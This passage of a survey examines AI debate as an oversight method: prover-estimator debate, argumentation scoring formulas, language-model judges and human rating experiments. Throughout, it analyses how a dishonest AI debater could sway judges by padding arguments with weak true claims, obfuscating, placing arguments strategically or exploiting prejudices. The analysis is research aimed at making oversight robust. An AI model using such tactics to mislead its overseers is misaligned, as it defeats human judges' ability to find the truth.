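An axiom such as monotony holds for every graph but doesn't account for the incentives of the debaters who build it. The equilibrium theorem covers the debaters' choices, but it requires a prover that can solve its own subclaims, training that reaches the equilibrium, and a human judge who is right about the final subclaim. It guarantees only average performance across many questions, so the verdict in any particular debate can still be wrong.

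A scoring formula could serve as the fixed rule in step 4 of prover-estimator debate, though nobody appears to have tried this. The drawn answers would determine which arguments are true. The formula would drop the false ones and score the rest, and the usual cut-off would turn the root's strength into "true" or "false". Using a formula this way would give the estimator a reason to state honest probabilities, and it would let the designer calculate ρ for each graph instead of assuming it.

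For example, fifty supporters worth 0.3 each total 15 if all of them are true. If the objections total 12, the root is true under quadratic energy as long as at least 40 supporters are true. It takes 11 false supporters to change the verdict, so ρ is 50/11, or about 4.5. If the objections total 14.9, one false supporter is enough, and ρ is 50. A judge could set a maximum for ρ in advance and return "undecided" when ρ exceeds it.

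However, this combination would not stop padding. With fifty true assurances worth 0.3 each against one wind-load objection, 48 of the assurances would have to be false for quadratic energy to return "false". This gives a ρ of about 1.04, so the padded argument is very stable. The assurances may also be true. The steel grade can be conservative and similar spans can have performed well even though this design ignores wind. The estimator would rate the assurances as probably true, the human judge would agree, and the design would pass.

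The equilibrium theorem guarantees the verdict that the fixed rule gives when every subclaim is answered correctly. If the rule is bad, that verdict may be false, and the debaters will still learn to reproduce it. Payoffs can discourage false subclaims, but the axioms and limits on the number of arguments are needed to determine how much true ones should count.

### Does training reach the equilibrium?

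The first end-to-end attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They updated the estimator in every round of training to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover every fifth round through reinforcement learning. Stronger language models stood in for the human judge.

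The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training, rather than scale alone. Their experiment is too small to show that. The 8-billion-parameter model had only 120 rounds of training, the debates were shallow, and even the largest model is tiny by current standards. The experiment shows that correct incentives are not enough if the models are too weak to respond to them. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, so we can learn almost nothing about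 it from their results.

Ordinary debate gives more encouraging results with stronger models. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters, with weaker models as judges, on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. The method selects whichever of several attempts the judge rates best, so it can favour answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. Where this happened, more rounds of debate reduced the problem. Optimising the critic as well as the proposer made no measurable difference, although the theory depends on an opponent that adapts. A computer can check the answers to all three kinds of task, so they are not the hardest test of obfuscation.

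### Spot checks and cooperation

A second debater may be unnecessary if an argument's conclusion holds despite some errors in the argument. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They design protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a verifier. Some of these protocols require the answer to stay the same even if a small share ε of the human judgements behind it is wrong. The verifier then needs to check a number of judgements roughly proportional to 1/ε, instead of all of them.

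This tolerance makes errors easier to find with random checks. If a conclusion can be false only when more than 2% of the argument's steps are wrong, 150 random checks will find at least one error about 95% of the time. If one false step in a thousand is fatal, the same number of checks will find it only about 14% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind can work for every computation. They suggest making human judgements more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. This would help with random mistakes, but not with a misunderstanding they all share.

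Jiang and colleagues still use two AI systems but ask them to cooperate. In their method, disagreement resolution, each system reads the other's argument, identifies the crux (the specific premise or step on which they disagree), and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After up to five turns, a weaker judge reads the transcript and decides. The researchers tested the method on the same 620 disputed questions that judges had answered with close to chance accuracy after a debate.

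| What the judge had to work with | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both systems | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Cooperation beat debate by about 13 percentage points, and even two separate arguments beat it by 8. But always trusting the system that was more often right would have been right 64.6% of the time. The judge also did very little, since the two systems agreed in at least 96% of cases and one judge model accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. Most of the remaining errors were therefore what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both systems settle on the wrong answer.

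Obfuscated arguments expose a serious weakness in the cooperative method of Jiang and colleagues, because a cooperative system that can't find a flaw may decide that there isn't one. GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 36% of its recorded moves. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both systems are trying to be honest, and they acknowledge that a dishonest one would undermine their method as well as debate.

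With the weakest judges, cooperation did 6.3 points better than debate, but with stronger judges it did about 3 points worse. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, similarly report that debate improves on advice from a single model only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

### What a safety case would need

Developers could use results like these in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for superintelligent AI. Besides debate, it requires evidence that the model isn't passing up strategies in training that would earn it much more reward, a protocol that solves the obfuscated-arguments problem, and good human judgements.

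They argue that if all this holds, training rewards the behaviour the developers want. If the system is also trained further while in use, they expect it to be aligned well enough for low-stakes work, where no single mistake is disastrous. Prover-estimator debate meets the requirement about obfuscated arguments only for questions the prover can split into stable subclaims that it can answer. The provers in Guan and Hou's experiment barely changed during training and kept earning little or no reward, so they would not meet the requirement about passing up reward.

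## Verdicts by language models, with and without a scoring formula

Calculations on the bridge debate start with a given graph and given base scores. In practice a language model would probably supply both, and the same model could instead read the debate and name a winner without a formula. A few experiments offer evidence on whether using a formula improves the verdicts.

### Ranking arguments by reading

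Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether language models rank a debate's arguments the way a formula would. They took debates whose argument graphs people had already drawn, removed the arrows, and gave the models only the arguments, in their original order. The models had to rank the arguments by their logical strength and by how they supported or attacked one another. The researchers scored the models against the ranking that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, produces when every base score is set to 0.5.

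One set of debates consisted of 19 short exchanges averaging 13 arguments each, most of them from the pro-and-con site DebatePedia. The other was the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, whose three acts contain 39, 33 and 11 arguments. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024.

With a plain instruction, the average rank correlation with QuAD on DebatePedia was 0.11, where 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples that spelled out the links before ranking the arguments. On the play, the same change raised it from 0.11 to 0.35. Even with the better prompt, the correlation fell with length, from 0.43 for the 11-argument act to 0.33 and 0.28 for the two long acts.

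The models also relied on the order of the conversation, which QuAD ignores. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing the graph, Llama 3 70B's correlation under the better prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. A debater facing such a judge could gain by choosing where to place an argument, even if its links to the other arguments stayed the same.

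These models are now outdated, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer ones. Sanayei and colleagues did try DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model. It did about as well as the best of the other four models on the play and worse than all of them on DebatePedia, and it often ignored the required output format.

A low correlation with QuAD does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, because other formulas disagree with QuAD too. One of the DebatePedia debates has eight arguments about whether random breath tests deter drunk driving. Sanayei and colleagues work through its QuAD scores, and the quadratic energy scores below were calculated separately on the same graph.

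| Argument | QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Root claim: random tests deter drunk driving | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Attack on the root: random tests don't necessarily reduce drunk driving | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Four arguments that nobody answered | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| Two supporters of the root, each with one rebuttal | 0.25 each | 0.40 each |

The root claim ranks sixth under QuAD and first under quadratic energy, and the verdict changes from "false" to "true". The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.59, so a model that reproduced quadratic energy perfectly would have scored only 0.59 on this debate. The answer key also gives the four unanswered arguments the same strength, though a judge should probably distinguish the one that cites a review by a European safety council from the one that just says most drunk drivers are caught in other ways.

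The models were better at finding links between arguments than at ranking. With the worked examples, they found the links on DebatePedia with an F1 score of 0.71, where a link counted only if both arguments and its type were right. This suggests having the model judge the links and using a formula for the arithmetic.

### GRASP and its four axioms

For their system GRASP, Misra and colleagues had five language models write 7,000 arguments on 50 debate motions. Six other models acted as judges, each scoring every ordered pair of arguments in a debate from 0 to 1 for how strongly one attacked the other.

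Call the score for argument i attacking argument j Wᵢⱼ. If k attacks i and i attacks j, then k defends j, and Dₖⱼ adds up the products Wₖᵢ × Wᵢⱼ over every such i. All strengths s start at 1, and the program repeats this update until they settle:

new sⱼ = (1 − γ) × sⱼ + γ × (1 + β × Σₖ Dₖⱼ × sₖ) / (1 + α × Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ × sᵢ)

Defenders raise an argument's strength through the top of the fraction, and attackers lower it through the bottom. The constants α and β set how much attack and defence count, and γ sets how far each update moves the strength. In the main experiments, α was 1, β was 0.6 and γ was 0.9. GRASP has no base scores, so an argument that nobody attacks keeps a strength of 1 whether it is true, false or irrelevant. It also has no root claim, so it ranks arguments without producing a verdict.

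Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths settle on a single set of values if

α ≤ 1 / (4 × largest total attack on any argument)

β ≤ 1 / (4 × largest total defence of any argument)

The experiments were far outside this range, so the theorem does not cover them. In one debate, one judge gave an average score of 0.42 to the ten attackers of an argument for requiring search warrants. These scores total 4.2, so the guarantee requires an α of at most 0.06, not 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and GRASP did converge on every artificial graph tested.

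The idea behind GRASP is a yes-or-no criterion that Misra and colleagues call structural sufficiency. An argument is sufficient if, for each of its attackers, some other argument attacks that attacker. They express this as four axioms:

- **Attack sensitivity.** An argument is not sufficient if it has an attacker that nothing attacks.
- **Defence reinstatement.** Attacking an attacker neutralises its attack.
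- **Structural locality.** An argument from which no path of arrows leads to a has no effect on whether a is sufficient.
- **Baseline sufficiency.** An argument without attackers is sufficient.

Defence reinstatement would help a dishonest debater, because an attack counts as answered once anything attacks it, however weak. In the bridge debate, the statement that the appendix includes wind load attacks the wind-load objection, so the root claim that the bridge is safe becomes sufficient. The honest debater can reply that the appendix describes a different bridge, but the root claim stays sufficient because the objection still has an attacker. The reply also makes the objection sufficient, so the criterion accepts both the root claim and the objection that refutes it.

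The numerical rule is more sensible. Suppose the objection attacks the root with a score of 1, and a worthless reply attacks the objection with a score of 0.05. The reply raises the root's strength only from 0.50 to 0.53, while the objection's strength is 0.95. But GRASP counts every reply twice, once for weakening the objection and once for defending the root, so padding works quickly. Eight such replies are enough to rank the root above the objection, by 0.72 to 0.71. (These figures are calculations from the update rule with the default constants.)

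Misra and colleagues also tested GRASP on small artificial graphs where the axioms imply that one argument should outrank another. GRASP violated 0.3% of these conditions, compared with 7.1% when β was set to 0, which removes the reward for defence. This comparison is as close as any of these experiments comes to removing a single axiom and measuring the effect, but it doesn't remove defence altogether, because attacking an attacker still weakens it. Because the conditions come from the same axioms that inspired the formula, the test shows that the formula does what its designers intended but doesn't show that the axioms lead to better judgements.

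### Agreement without accuracy

GRASP roughly doubled the agreement between judges, from a Kendall's tau of about 0.32 to 0.62. Kendall's tau compares rankings pair by pair. Two judges put a pair of arguments in the same order 81% of the time under GRASP, compared with about two-thirds when they ranked the arguments by reading the debate. The QuAD correlations above use a different measure, Spearman's rho.

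Almost all of this gain comes from adding up pairwise scores rather than from the defence term. GRASP's rankings had a correlation of −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, so the most heavily attacked arguments nearly always came last. One variant scales down the attack scores first, which makes its ranking practically identical to sorting by total attack, and its agreement was still about 0.60. Sorting by total attack alone would therefore have produced nearly the same main result.

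This agreement does not show that the verdicts are accurate, since a formula that ranked arguments by their number of letters would also make the judges agree perfectly. Misra and colleagues had no right answers to compare the verdicts with, because their motions concern policies such as banning stablecoins or abolishing the minimum wage. The risk of shared errors is greater when the judges resemble each other. Carro and colleagues found that, in panels of copies of one model, incorrect positions were at least as persuasive as correct ones.

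Some evidence suggests that the pairwise scores reflect whether one argument attacks another. On 12 pages from iDebate, a website where editors pair each point with a counterpoint, the judge models gave the intended counterpoint an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for other arguments. But the intended counterpoint received the highest attack score for only 23% of points.

Misra and colleagues then compared GRASP with human opinion. From 78,376 online debates, they kept 6,967 that had enough votes on which side was more convincing and a clear winner. They added up the GRASP scores on each side and predicted that the side with the higher total had won. These predictions were right for 49.3% of the 5,717 debates reserved for testing. The difference between the two totals had a correlation of −0.009 with the margin of victory. The side arguing against the motion won 59% of the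 6,967 debates, so always predicting that side would probably have been more accurate.

The paper concludes that GRASP measures how robust an argument is within the graph, which differs from how convincing people find it. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the result would look the same if the attack scores were mostly noise. Those scores came from RoBERTa, a model trained to recognise contradictions that is much older and smaller than the six judges. Adding up scores by side is also a poor way to reach a verdict, because every argument scores above 0, so a debater can raise its total by making more arguments.

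### Computed verdicts on true and false claims

Other experiments compare computed verdicts with known answers. Freedman and colleagues tested their system, ArgLLM, on claims from three question-answering datasets, which covered common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical exam questions. Using ArgLLM was about as accurate as asking the underlying language model directly or asking it to reason step by step.

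In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy for their method than for ArgLLM and both kinds of prompting on claims from the same three sources. A judge model compares each supporting argument with each attacking one and picks the more persuasive. A statistical model turns these wins and losses into scores, which the method blends with the original base scores before applying a formula in the style of DF-QuAD. In one medical example, the supporting and attacking arguments started with equal scores, which left the claim at 0.5 and the verdict at "false". After the comparison, the supporting argument had 0.7 and the attacking one 0.4, and the verdict became "true", which was correct.

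This improvement is almost no evidence about scoring formulas. The main comparison used one supporting and one attacking argument per claim. With that setup and a root that starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based formula all give the same verdict, which depends only on which argument is stronger. The improvement came from better argument scores. Wadhwa and colleagues also got substantially better results when a larger model judged the arguments than when each model judged its own.

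### A formula that adjusts a direct verdict

The largest comparison on real debates is by Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. They collected 2,186 true-or-false questions from six sources, including online debates, Oxford-style public debates, United States Supreme Court arguments and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. They removed any text that gave away the result.

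Their system, Qnt-Arg, works as follows:

1. For each speaker in the debate, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) writes one argument from that speaker's perspective and says whether it supports or attacks the root claim.
2. For each speaker, the model then writes one argument supporting and one attacking any of the arguments from step 1.
3. The model scores each argument's validity, which becomes its base score, and separately scores how well it bears on its target, which becomes the weight of the link.
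4. A decision model, which returns probabilities for preset answers instead of text, reads the original debate. Its probability that the root claim is true becomes the root's base score.
5. DF-QuAD computes the root's strength, and the verdict is "true" if it is at least 0.5.

Qnt-Arg answered 78.41% of the 2,186 questions correctly. The decision model from step 4 answered 76.99% correctly by itself, and no other direct method did better. The difference is 31 questions.

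| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two levels of arguments | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral root and one score for argument and link | 72.37% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral root | 74.75% |
| Qnt-Arg with one score for argument and link | 76.72% |
| Full Qnt-Arg | 78.41% |
| Language model reads the debate | 74.38% |
| Decision model reads the debate | 76.99% |
| Language model reads Qnt-Arg's graph and scores | 75.07% |

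ArgLLM did about 10 points worse than asking the language model directly, although it used the same kind of formula as Qnt-Arg. The simplest version of Qnt-Arg, which like ArgLLM starts the root at 0.5 and gives each argument a single score, did almost 8 points better than ArgLLM. That gap is probably because Qnt-Arg writes arguments from the speakers' perspectives, while ArgLLM makes up arguments for each side without tracking who argued what.

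Setting the root's base score to a neutral 0.5 lowers accuracy to 74.75%, more than two points below the decision model alone. The arguments and the formula therefore improve on the model's direct verdict only when that verdict is used as the base score. Qnt-Arg is best understood as holistic judging with a correction, so a dishonest debater who misleads the decision model still has an advantage. If that model gives a false claim 0.9, DF-QuAD returns "false" only if the combined attack exceeds the combined support by more than 0.44.

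How much the formula helps depends on how sure the decision model was. Where the model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.8, the formula fixed 25 errors and added 33. Han and colleagues' figures imply that this group contained roughly 1,270 questions. The whole improvement came from the other 900 or so, where the formula gained a net 39 correct answers. It would make sense to use the formula only when the direct verdict is uncertain, though someone would have to choose the cut-off before seeing the results. This approach would not help against a debater who makes the judge confident in a wrong answer.

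The last row of the table is the fairest test of the formula itself. Given the same graph, the same scores and the decision model's probability, the language model gave the right verdict 75.07% of the time, more than three points below DF-QuAD. This is decent evidence that a fixed formula can combine scores better than a language model can. But the language model also did worse than the probability it was given, which alone was right 76.99% of the time. The language model ran without its step-by-step reasoning mode, so a stronger judge might close the gap.

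Qnt-Arg would also be hard to use unchanged in an AI debate. Limiting each speaker to one direct argument about the root claim makes padding difficult, but the model may add reasons from its own knowledge when it writes on a speaker's behalf. It might turn a dishonest debater's vague assurance into a much better argument than the debater made.

### Who won and what was true

Most of the labels in these debates record who won. On ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, the label records whether a reply changed the original poster's view. In the Oxford-style debates, the winner is the side that gained more support in the audience. The Supreme Court and Wikipedia labels record what a group of people decided. A judge could predict all of these labels perfectly by knowing which arguments persuade people, including false ones.

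In one Oxford-style debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the decision model gave the "for" side only a 0.385 chance of winning. Qnt-Arg raised this to 0.526, correctly predicting a win. Without the effect of two arguments, the score would have been 0.492 and the prediction would have been wrong. Both arguments questioned the other side's emotional anecdotes, partly because these would reinforce existing opponents rather than win over undecided voters. The point about undecided voters is a good reason to expect the "for" side to win, but it has no bearing on whether sport should allow the drugs.

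The same problem affects *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies gradual semantics to ChangeMyView to detect persuasive arguments. One of its methods sets each argument's starting strength by its relevance to the topic, as a proxy for persuasive influence, but a dishonest debater can easily stay on topic.

Han and colleagues also tested fact-checking, where the labels do concern the truth of a claim. Each system received the same five retrieved passages per claim. Both Qnt-Arg and ArgRAG, an earlier system by other researchers, computed the verdict with quadratic energy.

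| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the passages | 76.92% | 76.50% | 84.42% |
| Decision model reads the passages | 75.94% | 79.50% | 86.50% |
| ArgRAG | 68.74% | 63.50% | 81.00% |
| Qnt-Arg | 70.38% | 75.00% | 86.00% |
| Qlt-Arg | 77.09% | 78.00% | 87.50% |

Here the computed verdicts did worse than the decision model on every dataset, with either five or ten passages. The gap was large on CONFACT, which is built around sources that contradict each other, making it the closest of the three datasets to a debate with a dishonest side. These less encouraging results are more relevant to AI debate than the 78.41%.

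Qlt-Arg, the last row, uses argumentation to advise a language model, which gives the verdict itself. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. Grounded semantics, the accept-or-reject rule, then determines which passages are accepted. The model sees all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted passages. In the version shown, it receives this advice only if the rule rejects at least one passage.

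One CONFACT question is whether a very hot pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline said it did, but the body of the same report said vomiting had caused the tear. The scoring model gave the body text 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the rule rejected the headline and the language model correctly answered "no". Because the method depends entirely on these scores, the rule would reject the correct passage instead if a dishonest debater could make the headline look more credible.

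### What the experiments say about axioms

None of these studies varies one axiom at a time while keeping the arguments and scores fixed. Sanayei and colleagues use one formula as the answer key. Han and colleagues use DF-QuAD for debates and quadratic energy for fact-checking, so they cannot compare the two formulas. Their ablations change the source of the scores but not the formula.

The ablations suggest that in ordinary debates the scores matter more than the axioms. Changing how Qnt-Arg assigns scores, while keeping DF-QuAD, lowers its accuracy by up to 6 points. Adding a second level of arguments, where the axioms about replies and rebuttals would start to matter, raises its accuracy only from 78.32% to 78.41%, and lowers ArgLLM's from 65.69% to 64.64%. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that, with holistic judges on code and logic problems, removing the rebuttals made no measurable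 difference and the critic's opening statement provided most of the benefit.

The choice of formula may still matter. In the bridge debate, the formulas differ when one side adds many weak arguments to the graph or persists with refuted ones. Speakers in these datasets had no reason to do either, since no formula was going to score them.

Researchers could start a better comparison by taking the graphs that Han and colleagues have already built and rescoring them with several formulas, without running a language model again. If all base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, DF-QuAD and quadratic energy differ on only one of the twelve principles, Franklin. But a difference in accuracy might still have a cause other than Franklin, because the two formulas also need different amounts of padding to change a verdict, and the principles don't determine that amount.

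### No test with a dishonest debater

No published experiment appears to combine a scoring formula with a debater assigned to defend a false answer. In ArgLLM and ART, a language model writes both sides with no incentive to favor either. In GRASP's debates, models argue assigned sides of policy questions that have no agreed answer. The lawyers and public debaters in the Qnt-Arg datasets wanted to win, but the labels do not identify which of them were defending something false.

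Even experiments with holistic judges often leave out dishonesty. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose whether to agree with a solution, so that no model had to argue against its own view. This design makes the comparison with a single adviser fairer, but it doesn't show what happens when a capable model tries to deceive the judge.

Telling a model to defend the false answer may not be a hard enough test. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models persuade better when they argue for what they believe. A model that has only been told to defend a false answer may therefore be a weaker opponent than one trained to win from either side.

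The dishonest debater would also need to know the formula and have time to adapt to it. Rescoring old debates can show which formula handles ordinary arguments best, but debaters use padding and last-minute replies in response to a particular scoring rule. A fair test would train a separate dishonest debater against each formula, on questions with known answers, and compare how often the false answer wins.

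## How human judges weigh arguments compared with the axioms

Researchers can test whether people follow an axiom without running an AI debate. They show people a few short arguments, ask how strong each one is, and compare the ratings with what the axiom requires.

Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, compared human judgments with the axioms. Their participants were 98 master's students in Belgrade who knew nothing about argumentation theory. After a short tutorial on arguments and attacks, the students did 16 tasks, each with two to four arguments, and rated every argument from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). Forty-one students saw only the text, and the other 57 also saw a graph with an arrow for each attack.

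Two of the principles they tested, anonymity and independence, are among the twelve. The other two come from work on graphs without base scores:

- **Void precedence.** An argument that nobody attacks is stronger than any argument that somebody attacks.
- **Maximality.** An argument that nobody attacks gets the highest possible score.

Anonymity was tested in two ways. Within a task, arguments in mirror-image positions should get equal ratings. Between tasks, two sets of arguments with the same graph should get the same ranking, whatever they are about. In one set, two historians disagree about the nationality of a painter's only wife, and both contradict Roger, who says the painter had several wives. In another set with the same graph, two detectives disagree about a murder weapon, and both contradict a suspect's son, who says she is innocent. Roger's argument and the son's should therefore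 have the same rank in their respective sets.

The table shows how often the ratings followed each principle.

| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity within a task | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Void precedence | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| Maximality | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Anonymity between tasks | 24.9% | 63.5% |

The formulas used here do not satisfy maximality either, so its low figures do not count against them. In one task, Ichiro says that the tennis association should give more money to young players, and nobody attacks this. A participant who half agrees might rate it 3 out of 4. That rating violates maximality but fits stability, under which an unanswered argument keeps its base score, whatever that is. Base scores can similarly account for violations of anonymity between tasks. For example, people may trust a detective over a suspect's son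 by a wider margin than they trust a historian over Roger.

Base scores can't justify violations of independence, because an unrelated argument gives no reason to rate the others differently. For three of the five pairs of tasks, at least 90% of the text-only group kept their ranking when unrelated arguments appeared, but only 54% and 39% did for the other two. Some of the changes may be due to people rating the same argument differently each time, but that alone would not explain why rankings changed so much more often in two of the pairs.

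*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), a follow-up, partially replicated these results. Graphs again improved compliance, but not for the newly added principles. A short tutorial improved performance on several principles, and drawing a graph helped people who had not been given one.

### When someone refutes an objection

Judges often have to reassess a claim after someone refutes an objection to it. Under grounded semantics, the accept-or-reject rule, the claim recovers completely, which is called reinstatement. Under the scoring formulas, it recovers only partly, because the refuted objection keeps some of its strength.

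In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen (2021) repeated a 2010 experiment by Rahwan and others that had only 20 participants. In one example, people read that the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt. They rated this conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). They rated it again after reading an objection (the battery is new today, so it works), and once more after reading a reply to the objection (the garage was closed today, so the battery can't be new).

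Across 103 participants, the conclusion's average rating was 5.61 before the objection and 5.21 after the reply. The rating had recovered most, but not all, of what it lost after the objection, as in 2010.

One proposed explanation was that people set their own doubts aside until the experimenter raises one. If so, showing all three arguments at once should have prevented the loss, but a second group who saw them that way gave an average rating of 5.12. A third group first read the general rules behind the example, such as that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed. They gave higher ratings throughout, but their rating of the conclusion recovered only partly.

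The scoring formulas predict incomplete recovery, but this finding does not help to choose between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two averages are 0.77 and 0.70. Calculating from the formulas, DF-QuAD gives this drop if the refuted objection keeps a strength of 0.09, quadratic energy if it keeps 0.31, and the Euler-based formula if it keeps 0.72. Suitable base scores could produce any of these three strengths.

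Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, asked 1,048 people, mostly in Britain, to rate all three arguments instead of only the first. Some of them read about the weather:

- **A:** It's not going to rain today.
- **B:** But there are clouds, so it will rain.
- **C:** Those are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain.

Suppose B is an objection to claim A, and C refutes B. The principle of simple reinstatement requires C to be at least as strong as A, and A to be stronger than B. Only 10 to 17% of people in each group gave ratings that met this requirement. In the largest group that read about the weather, people rated the refuted objection well above the claim it attacked, with averages on a five-point scale of 4.12 for C, 3.17 for B and 2.34 for A.

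A likely reason is that A is a bare assertion, while B and C give reasons. Base scores can account for part of this. When the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, quadratic energy reproduces the three averages with base scores of 0.43 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.78 for C. DF-QuAD cannot reproduce them, because an attacker with a score of 0.78 leaves B with at most 0.22, while people's average rescaled rating for B is 0.54.

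If these ratings reflect how people judge debates, a dishonest debater whose claims are repeatedly refuted would do better with human readers than under DF-QuAD. But the participants may have been rating how well each argument was made, not whether the reply had refuted it. Some may also have known that large cumulus clouds do bring showers. And each person saw only one scenario, so the result could be specific to these arguments.

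The other scenario used an appeal to nature. Argument A is that it doesn't matter whether you drink natural or lab-produced water, B is that natural things are healthier, and C is that the two kinds of water are chemically identical. C's average rating was about 3.6, compared with 4.1 for its counterpart in the weather scenario, and the odds that someone's ratings followed void precedence were 71% lower. A debater who knows a judge's prejudices could use them to weaken a sound rebuttal.

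Seeing the graph made no measurable difference to either principle here. Petrović and colleagues point out that the Belgrade students had a tutorial and their own participants did not, so people may need some teaching before a graph helps them.

### Readers who see a different graph

People can also appear to break an axiom because they see different attacks from those the researchers intended. In the car example, the researchers drew an arrow from the objection to the original argument. But the two contradict each other about whether the battery works, so a reader could reasonably think that each attacks the other. The reply then no longer settles the matter, and a lower rating for the conclusion makes sense. As Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note, Cramer and Guillaume found in an earlier experiment that some people do read such examples this way.

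Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, compared the links that participants saw between arguments in a dialogue with the links the researchers intended. In the first of their two dialogues, no more than half of the participants recognised all the intended links at any step, and only 30% did by the last step. They argue that models of human reasoning need support links and degrees of belief, not just attacks. In an AI debate, a human verdict and a computed one can therefore differ even if both follow the same axioms, because they are based on different graphs.

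Giving people the graph removes some of this ambiguity. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, showed participants the arguments and a picture of the attacks for twelve graphs of three to eight arguments. Of the accept-or-reject rules they compared, grounded semantics and a rule called CF2 best predicted people's evaluations. This is decent evidence that people use the structure when they can see it. But accept-or-reject rules don't specify how many weak arguments should equal a strong one, and padding depends on that.

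None of the rating experiments tested strict monotony, the axiom under which padding raises a claim's score. They used at most four arguments at a time and did not vary the number of supporters a claim had.

### A formula trained on changes of opinion

Researchers can fit a formula to people's judgments instead of checking those judgments against a formula. In *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, Pireaud, David and colleagues (2026) used 600 debates from an experiment on how persuasive GPT-4 is. Each debate had two participants, either of whom could be a person or GPT-4. People rated their agreement with the topic from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

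Language models split each debate into short units, marked which units support or attack others, and rated each unit and link on qualities such as clarity and emotional appeal. The formula combines these ratings into scores that serve much the same purpose as the base scores and link weights in the formulas described earlier. The topic's base score is the person's initial opinion, so a rating of 4 out of 5 becomes 0.75. Training then adjusts the formula's weights so that the topic's final strength comes close to the person's opinion after the debate.

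The main test was to predict whether a person would move between being against the topic, neutral and in favour.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always predict the more common outcome | 61.1% |
| Two expert annotators (25 debates only) | 62.0% |
| Best language model reading the debate | 64.4% |
| Best formula without training | 64.4% |
| Neural network that reads the graph | 66.7% |
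| Best trained formula | 72.2% |

The evidence for this improvement is limited. The test set had only 90 debates, so 72.2% accuracy amounts to ten more correct predictions than always choosing the more common outcome, and the difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). The 72.2% is also the best result from a search over 324 trainable formulas, each trained with several settings. When Pireaud and colleagues retrained that formula from ten random starting points, its average accuracy was 65.0%. An untrained formula that used one quality of the units and one quality of the links reached 71.1%, one fewer correct prediction, though this was also the best of many combinations.

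Predicting whether agreement rose, fell or stayed the same was harder. The best trained formula got 50.0% right in the main comparison, below the neural network's 56.7%.

The choice of formula could in principle show whether people add up arguments or respond only to the best one on each side. Pireaud and colleagues had two versions of the data, with the same graphs but qualities rated by different language models, and the results disagreed. In one version, 16 of the 17 trained formulas that tied for best at predicting a change of position added up the arguments. In the other, the single best formula compared only the strongest supporter with the strongest attacker. These results don't establish which description of people is right, so they also leave open whether padding would work, since it would work only on people who add up arguments.

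The graphs are another source of error. On ten debates, two experts agreed closely on how to split the text (a kappa of 0.90) but less on the links (0.61). The language model that drew all 600 graphs agreed with the experts even less on the links (0.44).

These opinion changes, like most of the labels used to test Qnt-Arg, record what persuades people rather than what is true. A formula that predicted them much more accurately would therefore still be a bad judge, and a dishonest debater could use it to rehearse. Misra and colleagues had the reverse problem with GRASP, whose scores did not predict which side voters found more convincing.

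### Modelling an outside observer

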